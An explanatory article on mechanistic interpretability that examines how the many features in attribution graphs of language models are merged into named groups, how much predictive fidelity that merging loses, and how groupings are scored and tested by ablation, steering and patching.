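# Measuring the fidelity lost when neural network circuit components are merged into groups

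## Merging circuit components into groups, and what can be lost

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal parts. One of its basic objects is the circuit, which *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a subgraph of a model's whole computation that leaves out everything irrelevant to the output of interest. The nodes of a circuit are components of the network, and its edges represent the effect of one component on another. A circuit for a single short sentence can have thousands of nodes, which is too many for anyone to follow, so researchers merge them into a handful of named groups and use the resulting small graph to explain the behaviour. The small graph is easier to read but may not predict what the network will do, so researchers can measure how well it does.

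### From neurons to features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its attention layers move information between token positions, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with neurons. Researchers choose which of these parts to count as components. *MechRL* (2026), for instance, treats GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, as 144 attention heads and twelve MLP layers. Every component writes to a shared stream that all later components read, so these 156 nodes already have roughly 32,000 edges.

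Heads and MLP layers are large and do many unrelated jobs. Neurons are much smaller, but one neuron still often responds to several unrelated concepts, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Much recent work therefore uses features, which are units in a second network trained to stand in for part of the first. A common choice for the second network is a transcoder, which is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It does this through a much wider set of units, often at least 32 times as wide as the input (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*), with only a few active at once. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages of text on which it is most active. Features often stand for something with a name, such as the word "Dallas" or the state of Texas.

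Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all of a model's MLP neurons with transcoder features and called the result a replacement model. Their largest version for an 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy cases. To study one prompt at a time, they built a closer copy, the local replacement model. It fixes the attention patterns at their values in the original model on that prompt and adds an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP layer's output. Without interventions, its outputs on that prompt match the original's exactly.

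An attribution graph maps the connections in the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features (each at a particular token position), the prompt tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. An edge's weight is the source node's activation multiplied by a fixed linear weight between source and target. With the attention patterns frozen, a feature's incoming edge weights add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes its threshold.

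### The Dallas prompt

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs with an example that several later papers have reused. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, answers "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The paper investigated whether the model does the same or has memorised the answer.

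The raw graph is too large to be much help with this. A transcoder of this kind has on the order of a hundred active features at each token position, so the graph for a prompt of eight or ten words starts with many hundreds of nodes and can have millions of edges. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, traced nearly the same prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and still had 1,182 features after discarding the least influential ones. They give 600 to 5,000 as the usual range for a short factual prompt. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, reduced the Dallas graph for the same model to 42 features, but only by pruning much more aggressively. They also used a different set of transcoders, so the two counts are not strictly comparable.

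Many of the surviving nodes look like near-duplicates. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, an acronym prompt containing the word "Digital" activated three features, each for "digital" in different cases and contexts. The only relevant information they carried for this prompt was that the word starts with a D, and all three had positive edges to the same later nodes. Transcoders tend to split concepts this way. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

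It is natural to treat such nodes as one group, usually called a supernode in an attribution graph. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by hand into supernodes with names like "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the grouped graph, the two-step route appears as a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", joined by another from "capital" through "say a capital". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to the answer, which form a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Grouping features by hand is slow, and Patel and colleagues put the full annotation of one graph at one to two researcher-hours.

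A partition assigns every kept component to exactly one group, and its grain is how fine or coarse the groups are. At the finest grain each component is its own group, and at the coarsest there is a single group. Groupings used in practice vary widely between these extremes. On the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a public human annotation sorts 21 features into five groups, while Birardi and Paulo's automated method sorts 458 into eight. The human annotation does not partition the 1,182 features in their graph, because it leaves most of them ungrouped. Anyone measuring what such a grouping loses must first decide whether the ungrouped features count as dropped or as groups of one.

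### Testing a graph by changing the model

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the network, so its edges are hypotheses about the network itself. Researchers test them by intervening on the network, changing a component's activation partway through a run and observing what happens downstream.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets a component to zero. Scaling multiplies a component's activation by a steering factor: 1 changes nothing, 0 is ablation, 2 doubles the activation and −1 reverses its sign. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative factors because setting features to zero did not change the output enough. Patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. In a standard example, the first input is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the next word should be "John", and the second input has a name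 swapped so that the answer changes. If copying a component's value from the second run into the first changes the first run's answer, that component carries information about which name to give. The interchange interventions used in work on causal abstraction are a form of patching.

Researchers working with grouped graphs usually change every member of a group at once, which is a joint intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues pushed the "Dallas" features to negative values, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. They then suppressed the "Texas" group and switched on "California" features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento".

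Arora and colleagues ran a version of the Dallas test on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using neurons instead of features and an algorithm instead of the human annotator. Before ablation, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating a group tied to the first token of capital cities made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. Most other groups had little effect on the top answers when ablated alone.

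### Three losses that are easy to confuse

Between the network and a five-box diagram of it there are three separate places where accuracy can leak away.

The replacement model's features reconstruct the network's MLP outputs imperfectly. The error terms correct for this when the prompt is undisturbed, but they do not guarantee that the replacement model and the network will respond alike to an intervention. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers.

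Pruning then drops nodes, usually by ranking them by their influence on the output through all paths in the graph and keeping the highest-ranked. With default settings, this removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. Completeness, one measure of this loss, is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features still in the graph. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

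Merging comes last. It replaces several of the nodes that survived pruning with one, and the cost of doing so is the merging loss: the drop in predictive accuracy caused by merging alone, with the set of kept components held fixed. If K is that set and P is a partition of it, then

merging loss = accuracy with each component of K as its own node − accuracy with K merged according to P

where "accuracy" means how well a graph predicts the model's behaviour over some stated set of tests. The errors of the replacement model and the gaps left by pruning are present in both terms, so the difference isolates what merging did.

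Existing scores do not measure this, even when researchers compute them on grouped graphs. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo report a completeness of 0.83 for their eight groups and 0.70 for the human annotation. They also report a replacement score, the share of influence from input to output that flows through grouped features, of 0.53 for their groups and 0.30 for the human annotation. As they define them, both scores depend only on which features belong to some group, so shuffling the same 458 features into eight random groups would change neither score. The gap between the two annotations therefore reflects how much each one kept.

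Ameisen and colleagues write that manual grouping "likely loses information". They deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams account for, leaving that to future work. Such a measurement would not have isolated the loss from grouping, because the diagrams also leave out nodes that the researchers considered necessary but boring, such as features for "this is a math problem" on addition prompts.

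### Where merging begins to lose information

Grouping several nodes loses no information by itself. Suppose a group has three members with activations 3, 1 and 5, and its state is the list (3, 1, 5). The list contains every member's value, and a change to one member can still be described as a change to one entry. If the edges also stay separate, the grouped graph makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so the merging loss is zero, but the graph is no simpler than the original.

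Merging can lose fidelity when a shorter summary replaces the list of the members' activations. In an invented example, two "Texas" features with activations 3 and 1 feed a "say Austin" feature with weights 2 and 0.5. Their joint contribution is 6 + 0.5 = 6.5. If we summarise the pair by its total activation, 4, and give the merged node a single weight of 6.5 / 4 = 1.625, the merged graph is exactly right on this prompt. It is also right if we double both activations, since the true and predicted contributions are then both 13. But if we ablate only the first feature, the true contribution falls to 0.5, while the merged graph, with a total activation of 1, predicts 1.625. If the two weights were equal, the total activation would be enough in every case. The merging loss therefore depends on how the members' effects differ and on which changes the test includes.

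Averages can lose information in the same way. Arora and colleagues describe each group by the mean of its members' profiles, which record how much each input token contributes to a member and how much the member contributes to each candidate output. Two members that push the same output in opposite directions would partly cancel in this mean, and the method tries to put such members in separate groups. A verbal label is an even cruder summary. For example, the "Texas" group of Lindsey and colleagues includes a feature that is active on text about law and government in Texas. The label omits this detail, which hardly matters for the Dallas prompt but might matter for a question about Texan courts. When Patel and colleagues had a language model group and label features on arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found there.

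Merging edges can also lose information. If six features feed another six, up to 36 edges become one arrow. Ameisen and colleagues compute its weight by summing the edges from all the source members and then taking a weighted average over the target members, so the arrow no longer shows which member affected which. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a related effect when circuits are scored by their source nodes rather than edge by edge, which makes many different sets of edges look like a single faithful circuit. This may help someone looking for the scale at which causes are easiest to describe, but it makes it hard to tell whether the circuit is unique.

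How much of this loss is acceptable depends on what a group is for, and researchers hold three views on that. One view is that a group is a reading aid, which succeeds if it helps a person understand the model's computation. A more demanding view is that the rest of the model should respond as the grouped graph predicts when all the members of a group change together. The strictest view, from work on causal abstraction, requires each group to act as one variable of a simpler causal model, so that intervening and simplifying give the same result in either order.

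## The view that groups are reading aids

Patel and colleagues explicitly take the least demanding of the three views, that a group is a reading aid. They treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses and look for the simplest annotation that gives insight into a model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues describe most of their graphs similarly. A typical hypothesis is "feature A activates feature B, which makes token X more likely".

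### Why readability might be the right standard

The simplest argument for this view is the size of the graphs. Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so a reader will usually learn very little from the ungrouped version. A rough diagram of five boxes is more useful if it suggests one good experiment.

The ungrouped graph also may not be the right baseline. Ameisen and colleagues found that features seem to become more specific as the transcoder grows, so the number of separate features for saying "during" depends partly on the size chosen for the transcoder. A researcher who merges these features may only be undoing a split that the transcoder introduced. On this account, a single feature often contributes only part of a step in the computation, and the group is the more natural unit.

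The right grouping also depends on the prompt. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues grouped features for "Michael", "Michael Jordan" and other celebrities. They also included some features that respond to several unrelated things. One of these features is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. The group's label describes that feature poorly in general, but on this prompt the feature shares the facet that matters. A fixed standard of similarity would probably have excluded it.

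Finally, mistakes should do little harm, because researchers go on to test the hypotheses. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model writes rhyming poetry, their graphs and steering experiments gave evidence that it plans ahead. Patel and colleagues point out that fully characterising this planning has been left to separate papers.

This last argument has a gap, because an experiment can refute a hypothesis that a grouping suggests but cannot reveal one that the grouping kept the reader from forming. If two parallel pathways are merged into one group, nobody thinks to test them separately. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens in their own work. Addition is structured enough for them to tell several pathways apart, but on ordinary language prompts they think they are probably merging many specialised roles into broad groups such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request". Groups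 therefore need some measure of what they leave out, even if they are only used as reading aids.

### Grouping by hand

Ameisen and colleagues choose their groups to suit the claim they are making. They group features that are active in similar contexts, that have similar effects on the output, or that have similar incoming or outgoing edges. They generally want a group's members to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. They also tried clustering features automatically, using either the directions in which features write their output or the graph's matrix of edge weights, but no automated method covered the full range of groupings that their claims required.

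These two wishes are quite weak, because effects can share a sign and still differ greatly in size. The two "Texas" features in the earlier example, with weights of 2 and 0.5, both push "say Austin" upwards, but the merged graph made a wrong prediction when only one of them went to zero. Ameisen and colleagues also treat the wishes as preferences and don't score how well a group satisfies them.

Hanna and colleagues built the manual procedure into a public interface, where users pin important nodes and combine those that seem to do similar work. In their graph for the Dallas prompt, the "Texas" group has six features, all at the "Dallas" token but spread from layer 4 to layer 20. One of the six is also active at the next token, "is", where the annotator left it ungrouped, though another annotator could reasonably have included it. Hanna and colleagues call creating supernodes highly manual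 and suggest that combining circuits from many prompts into one account could require ways to scale it up.

Ameisen and colleagues did not try to quantify how coherent their groups are, leaving readers to judge, and they did not measure how much their simplified diagrams explain. For individual features, they ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and compared the results with the influence that the graph assigns to each feature over later ones. They found a rank correlation of 0.72, but give no such figure for groups. They warn that manual grouping probably loses information, and that it makes generalisation hard to study because different members of the same category may be active on different prompts.

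### The weight of an arrow between groups

A grouped graph needs a weight for each arrow. For a source group S and a target group T, Ameisen and colleagues use

weight(S → T) = Σₜ x(t) · [Σₛ A′(t, s)] / Σₜ x(t)

where t runs over the members of T, s runs over the members of S, and x(t) stands for a quantity they call frac_external. In the average over target members, x(t) serves as the weight.

The names, together with the researchers' pseudocode for pruning, suggest that A′(t, s) is the share of t's total input that comes from s, and that x(t) is the share of t's input that comes from outside T. The example here relies on that inference. Suppose a "Dallas" group has members d₁ and d₂, and a "Texas" group has an early member t₁ and a later member t₂:

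| Target | From d₁ | From d₂ | From t₁ | From elsewhere | x(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| t₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The "Dallas" group supplies 0.5 of t₁'s input and 0.2 of t₂'s, so the arrow has weight (1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2) / 1.4 ≈ 0.41. A plain average would be 0.35. The formula gives t₁ more weight because t₂ gets most of its input from its own group. If A′ counted only input from outside the target group, t₂'s share would become 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 and the arrow's weight would be 0.5.

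Many different wirings produce the same arrow. If d₁ supplied all 0.5 of t₁'s input from the "Dallas" group and d₂ supplied none, the arrow's weight would not change on either reading, but ablating d₁ alone would cut t₁'s input by 50% instead of 30%.

The formula is also a reason to want effects of the same sign. If A′ keeps the signs of the edges, a member that excites a target and one that suppresses it cancel out, so the arrow can vanish even though both effects are strong. If A′ uses absolute values, as the pruning code does, the same two members produce a strong arrow even though their joint effect is close to zero. When every edge between two groups has the same sign, both versions give a weight of the same size.

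### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues compute the completeness and replacement scores from a matrix A, which holds the absolute weight of every edge, scaled so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the entries along it. Adding up paths of every length gives

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of B is the influence of one node on another through all routes. A node's influence on the output, w(n), is the average of its influence on the candidate output tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

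*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives compact definitions of the scores. Completeness is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error terms, averaged over nodes with their influence as the weight:

completeness = Σₙ w(n) · (1 − e(n)) / Σₙ w(n)

where e(n) is the share of n's input that comes from error terms. Replacement is the fraction of end-to-end influence that travels from the prompt to the output entirely through features. After pruning, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as error too.

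The two scores can differ widely. Suppose the prompt feeds one feature, that feature feeds a second, and the second feeds the output, with 10% of the input at each of the three steps coming from error. Completeness is 0.9, because 90% of every node's input is accounted for. Replacement is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, because a path counts only if it is free of error at every step. Ameisen and colleagues report a case in which two kinds of transcoder, applied to the same prompt, had nearly equal completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The higher replacement score came from cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later layer, which tends to shorten the paths.

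Birardi and Paulo count only the grouped features when they apply these scores to a grouped graph. The scores therefore depend on the matrix A, the output probabilities and the set K of grouped features, but not on the partition P of K, so reshuffling their groups would change neither score. Because merging loss compares two partitions of the same K, it would always be zero if measured with these scores.

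A researcher could avoid this by computing the scores from the arrows of the merged graph. The scores might then change with the partition, but they would still describe only the graph's arithmetic, because computing them doesn't test any prediction about the network.

The scores can even conflict with readability. Assigning every leftover feature to some group, however badly it fits, would generally raise both scores, but a good annotator leaves out features that would clutter the diagram. The scores are better suited to comparing sets of features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* uses them this way on unpruned graphs from 300 conversations. (SAEs, or sparse autoencoders, learn features by reconstructing a network's activations.) Features learned for whole turns of conversation scored better than single-token features aggregated over the turn afterwards. The two graphs contain different features, so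 the gap between them doesn't measure the loss from merging, but it hints that learning coarse units directly may work better than merging fine ones.

### Letting a language model do the grouping

Patel and colleagues automated the annotator's job with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. For each feature in a pruned graph of Gemma-2-2B, the annotating model first writes a short description, based on five texts that activate the feature and on the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the descriptions in three phases:

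1. It reads the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups, and assigns each feature to a group or leaves it ungrouped.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, mostly adding them to existing groups or leaving them out. It can create new groups, but only rarely.
3. It reviews the whole result, drops irrelevant groups, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

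Under the instructions, the annotating model should merge two groups with the same role if "their separation does not help a reader understand the reasoning differently". On the Dallas prompt, it might merge the neighbouring Southern states but keep Texas separate. It must also keep features for a concept separate from features for saying it, and leave grammatical features ungrouped. Annotating a graph of about 80 nodes costs three to six cents, and one of about 585 nodes costs 61 cents.

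The annotating model has no access to the edges, layers or token positions, so it cannot check whether the members of a group promote each other or whether their effects on later nodes have the same sign, except where the descriptions give some indication.

Patel and colleagues evaluated the groups on 15 graphs that people had annotated for Hanna and colleagues' library, with prompts such as "Mexico:peso :: Europe:" and "The keys on the cabinet". They had a language model summarise each group in one description, then gave a judge model two tests. In feature detection, the judge picks the one feature description out of ten that belongs to the group, so guessing gives 10%. In text detection, it picks the five passages out of ten that activate features in the group, so guessing gives 50%. In both tests, the wrong answers come from ungrouped features in the same graph.

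| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 4.91 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automated, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 3.98 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automated, top 100 | 48.5 | 7.1 | 7.08 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automated, top 150 | 68.1 | 7.5 | 9.43 | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| Automated, top 200 | 88.5 | 8.1 | 11.62 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
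| Automated, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 26.42 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

Human and automated groups both score far better than random ones, so the tests can at least detect an incoherent grouping. Patel and colleagues conclude that their automated groups are as interpretable as the human ones or slightly more so. On text detection the two score about the same, and the human groups do very slightly better when Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 is the judge.

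The automated groups score clearly higher on feature detection with all three judges, but the comparison probably favours them. The annotating model sorts features by their descriptions, and the test measures whether a judge can do the same. Human annotators can also use the edges and the rest of the graph, which are not part of the test. They grouped only about 34 features per graph, so some of the wrong answers may be features closely related to the right one that the annotators left ungrouped.

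### Why detection scores cannot set the grain

Text detection scores in the table stay between 81.7% and 84.2% as the average group grows from about 4 features to about 26. But the number of grouped features also rises, from 27 to 208, while the number of groups stays near seven or eight, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of group size. A clean test would divide the same features into different numbers of groups. Still, scores that vary this little give a researcher no basis for choosing one group size over another.

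This is unsurprising given where the test's wrong answers come from. Suppose we merge the "Dallas" and "Texas" groups in the Dallas graph into one called "Texan places". The wrong answers would still come from ungrouped features, many of which concern grammar or unrelated topics, so a judge would probably find the Texan passages as easily as before. But the step from Dallas to Texas, the main finding of the original graph, would be hidden inside the merged group. Taking the wrong answers from other groups would penalise needless splits, such as two separate "Texas" groups, but not this merger.

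### Finding the intermediate step

A more direct way to evaluate a reading aid is to check whether it shows a step we already know to look for. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one. The intermediate place was a US state in 50 of them and another country in the other 50. Their method produced a group for the intermediate place on 97 of the prompts. On two of the other three, the relevant features were in the graph but the method had not grouped them, and on the third, the pruned graph contained none.

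They also tested whether these groups affect the network's answers. Setting a group's features to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered the prompt correctly. This is good evidence that the method finds real intermediate steps, but weaker evidence about the boundaries of the groups, because a group counts as a success if its label names the right place, even if it contains only some of the relevant features.

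The method also depends on components that are easy to describe. When Patel and colleagues ran it on the same prompts with raw neurons instead of transcoder features, it grouped 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the features. On a prompt about Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the features but not among the neurons.

When annotation takes little effort, researchers can search for hypotheses on a large scale. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had another language model rate how interesting each one was, and reviewed the top ten by hand. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and many of the active features concerned rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When they let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the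 model was planning ahead. The river features might also be active just because a "North Fork" is usually a river. An experiment could distinguish these explanations, but nobody would have thought to run it without the grouped graph.

### Coherent groups that miss the mechanism

Arithmetic is the hardest case for this view. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model adds numbers along parallel pathways, one that computes the final digit exactly and others that estimate the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues applied their method to Gemma-2-2B on about 200 addition prompts to see whether the groups the method produced would show anything similar.

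Only 12 of the 1,885 groups, fewer than 1%, had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Another 65% had names for surface tokens, such as "plus sign", and 29% had names for outputting some number. On 20 of these graphs, the groups nevertheless scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that the detection scores measure whether a group is internally coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. Gemma-2-2B may add numbers differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which case there was less to find. Even then, the scores would not be evidence of meaningful structure, because they were high although so few names described a mechanism.

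Better descriptions might help. Ameisen and colleagues could group addition features by mechanism because they plotted each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they had only example texts, which is close to what GPT-5 mini had, they also made numerous mistakes. For example, they took a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. A reader with that label would wrongly expect the feature to be active on 2 + 3.

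Predictions of this kind could provide a test that suits the view better than any of these scores. Ameisen and colleagues left readers to judge their groups, and Patel and colleagues used language models as judges, so neither team measured what people could do with a grouped graph. An experimenter could show some people the grouped graph and others the same components ungrouped, and ask both to predict how the network responds to a changed prompt or an intervention. The merging loss for human readers would be the ungrouped readers' accuracy minus the grouped readers' accuracy. It might well be negative, since few people could predict anything from 585 separate nodes. A negative loss would be the best evidence yet for treating groups as reading aids.

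## The view that a group is tested by moving all its members together

In Patel and colleagues' addition experiment, the groups scored well on detection, although hardly any were labeled with a mechanism. On a stricter view, a group belongs in the graph if the model responds as the group's label predicts when all its members are changed at once. If the label is "Texas", suppressing the whole group should make the model lose the information about the state, and boosting it on a prompt about another state should bring Texas into the answer.

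One reason to test a group as a whole is that its effect can be spread across so many members that none of them matters much alone. Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma-2-2B name Mark Zuckerberg on prompts about other companies' founders by amplifying features taken from a prompt about Facebook. They succeeded when they amplified all 67 features, but not when they amplified only the one, three, five or ten most influential, at any of four strengths.

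Intervening also avoids a weakness of scores based on descriptions. Birardi and Paulo cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that automatic interpretability scores for sparse autoencoder features can be about the same in a randomly initialised network as in a trained one. A random network has not learned the state capitals, so no group of its features could pass a test that requires the network to output the right one. The test also does not depend on how a group was formed, so it can compare human and automated groupings directly.

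### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues had to solve a technical problem before they could move a group. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the model at one layer but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Suppressing a feature by subtracting what it writes at each layer as the model runs risks counting its effect twice.

Suppose a feature contributes 2 units of some signal at layer 5 and 1 unit at layer 6, and the unit at layer 6 is the network's response to the 2 units from layer 5. If we subtract the 2 units and let the network continue, layer 6 no longer produces its unit. If we then also subtract the feature's unit at layer 6, the signal drops by 4 units in total, although the feature contributed only 3.

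Constrained patching avoids this by not letting the layers under intervention react:

1. Run the model normally, recording the MLP outputs, feature activations and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers and a steering factor M.
3. At each layer ℓ in the range, start from the recorded MLP output and add (M − 1) · a · d(ℓ) for every feature in the group, where a is the feature's recorded activation and d(ℓ) is the vector it writes to that layer.
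4. Run the model onwards from the last layer in the range, keeping the attention patterns at their recorded values but letting later MLPs respond.
5. Compare later features and the output with the original run.

In the example, ablating the feature (M = 0) over layers 5 and 6 now removes exactly 3 units. Setting M = −1 doubles the change.

However, nothing inside the range of layers can respond to the intervention. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the "Analytics" features act mostly through groups such as "say _A" and "say DAG" in layers 13 and beyond. If the range includes those layers, the "say" features there keep their recorded activations and the intervention loses most of its effect. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppression to level off as the end of the range approaches layer 13, then shrink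 as it moves towards the final layer.

They also describe an alternative called iterative patching. Judging by its name and the contrast they draw with constrained patching, it appears to work through the range step by step, letting earlier changes affect later layers. This would capture the downstream effects that constrained patching blocks, but it would need another way to avoid counting them twice.

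### Suppressing groups one at a time

On the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups with a factor of −1. They then added up the activations in each of the other groups and divided by that group's original total. For example, if a group's two members fall from 4 and 6 to 1 and 2, the result is 0.3.

The results agreed with the graph. Suppressing the group for a word weakened the group for saying that word's first letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". The results were similar for the parallel paths in the Michael Jordan prompt, where suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group strongly affected the answer "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group.

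Arithmetic allows a more precise test because the model's answer can be wrong by a single digit. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the group for "ends in 6" weakened the final-digit pathway but left the pathways for the size of the sum mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers. The groups were much better at predicting which pathway would be disrupted than at predicting the model's answer.

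Ameisen and colleagues call this kind of validation "very coarse". They mostly checked whether effects went in the right direction, although their graphs make much finer predictions. For each group, they tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect on the output, so the reported sizes are best cases. A group's total can also hide members that responded quite differently from one another.

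The steering factors are another reason for caution. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so a factor of −1 puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself. When the researchers steered the "Analytics" features individually, they used a factor that was large even compared with those in their other experiments. A graph that correctly predicts the direction of the model's response to strong steering may still be wrong about the size of its response to a mild change.

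Freezing attention also makes some confirmations nearly automatic. The weight of a direct edge measures how much the source adds to the target along a linear path through the frozen attention layers, and the intervention acts along the same path. A target just after the patching range is therefore almost certain to move in the direction of the edge. Birardi and Paulo give this as a reason for leaving attention free in their own tests. On the acronym prompt, the effects that pass through later MLPs are more informative, because the intervention does not fix those MLPs.

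### Grouping neurons by what drives them and what they do

The groups in these experiments were made by hand. Arora and colleagues built a pipeline, ADAG, to find groups automatically, and designed it partly with joint interventions in mind. It is meant to put components with opposing effects in separate groups, because steering them together would partly cancel those effects.

The method starts from a graph of MLP neurons, keeping each neuron whose activation, multiplied by its gradient effect on the top five outputs, exceeds 0.5% of those outputs' sum. It then computes an attribution profile for each neuron on each prompt. The profile combines the neuron's input attribution (what each token contributes to it) with its output contribution (what it contributes to each candidate output).

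Arora and colleagues use these profiles because neurons are usually interpreted from the text immediately around the token where they are active, and that text often doesn't show what drives them. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the preceding eight tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. A neuron's effects can also appear far from where it is active. More than half the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to an output was at an earlier position than the prediction.

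To compare two neurons on a prompt, the method computes the cosine similarity of their input attributions and, separately, of their output contributions. It replaces negative similarities with zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

where a is the input similarity and c the output similarity. (If both are zero, so is the result.) The harmonic mean is low if either value is low. Two neurons with a = 0.9 and c = 0.1 get 0.18, compared with 0.5 from an ordinary average, and two that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions get 0. The method averages these values over all the prompts where both neurons are in the graph.

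Spectral clustering then uses the similarity matrix S to divide the neurons into groups. It treats the neurons as a network linked by their similarities and cuts the network where the links are weak. The algorithm forms the normalised Laplacian L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2), where D is a diagonal matrix holding each neuron's total similarity. The eigenvectors for the k smallest eigenvalues of L give each neuron k coordinates, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. The researcher chooses k.

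Arora and colleagues score the result in three ways. Size variation is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean, so lower values mean more even clusters. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons resemble their own cluster more than the nearest other one. The last score is the share of pairs within a cluster whose contributions to the outputs all have opposite signs. On prompts about state capitals, some of the variants they tried gave these scores with 16 and 64 clusters:

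| Method | Size variation (16 / 64) | Silhouette (16 / 64) | Opposing pairs (16 / 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised (chosen) | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalised | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised | 1.91 / 3.05 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, unnormalised | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
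| k-means on the joined profiles | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |

The chosen method almost eliminates opposing pairs and keeps the clusters fairly even, but its silhouette scores are low, so many neurons sit near the border between two clusters. The scores also come from the same profiles used for grouping, so they measure how well the algorithm groups those profiles, not whether the groups act as units in the network.

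### Do the automatic groups behave as labelled?

The pipeline also generates the labels. One language model proposes descriptions of a group, and another predicts the group's profile from each description alone. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles. On eight hand-made groups for the Dallas prompt, an expert's descriptions averaged 0.78 for inputs and 0.65 for outputs. The best of 20 automatic attempts averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs.

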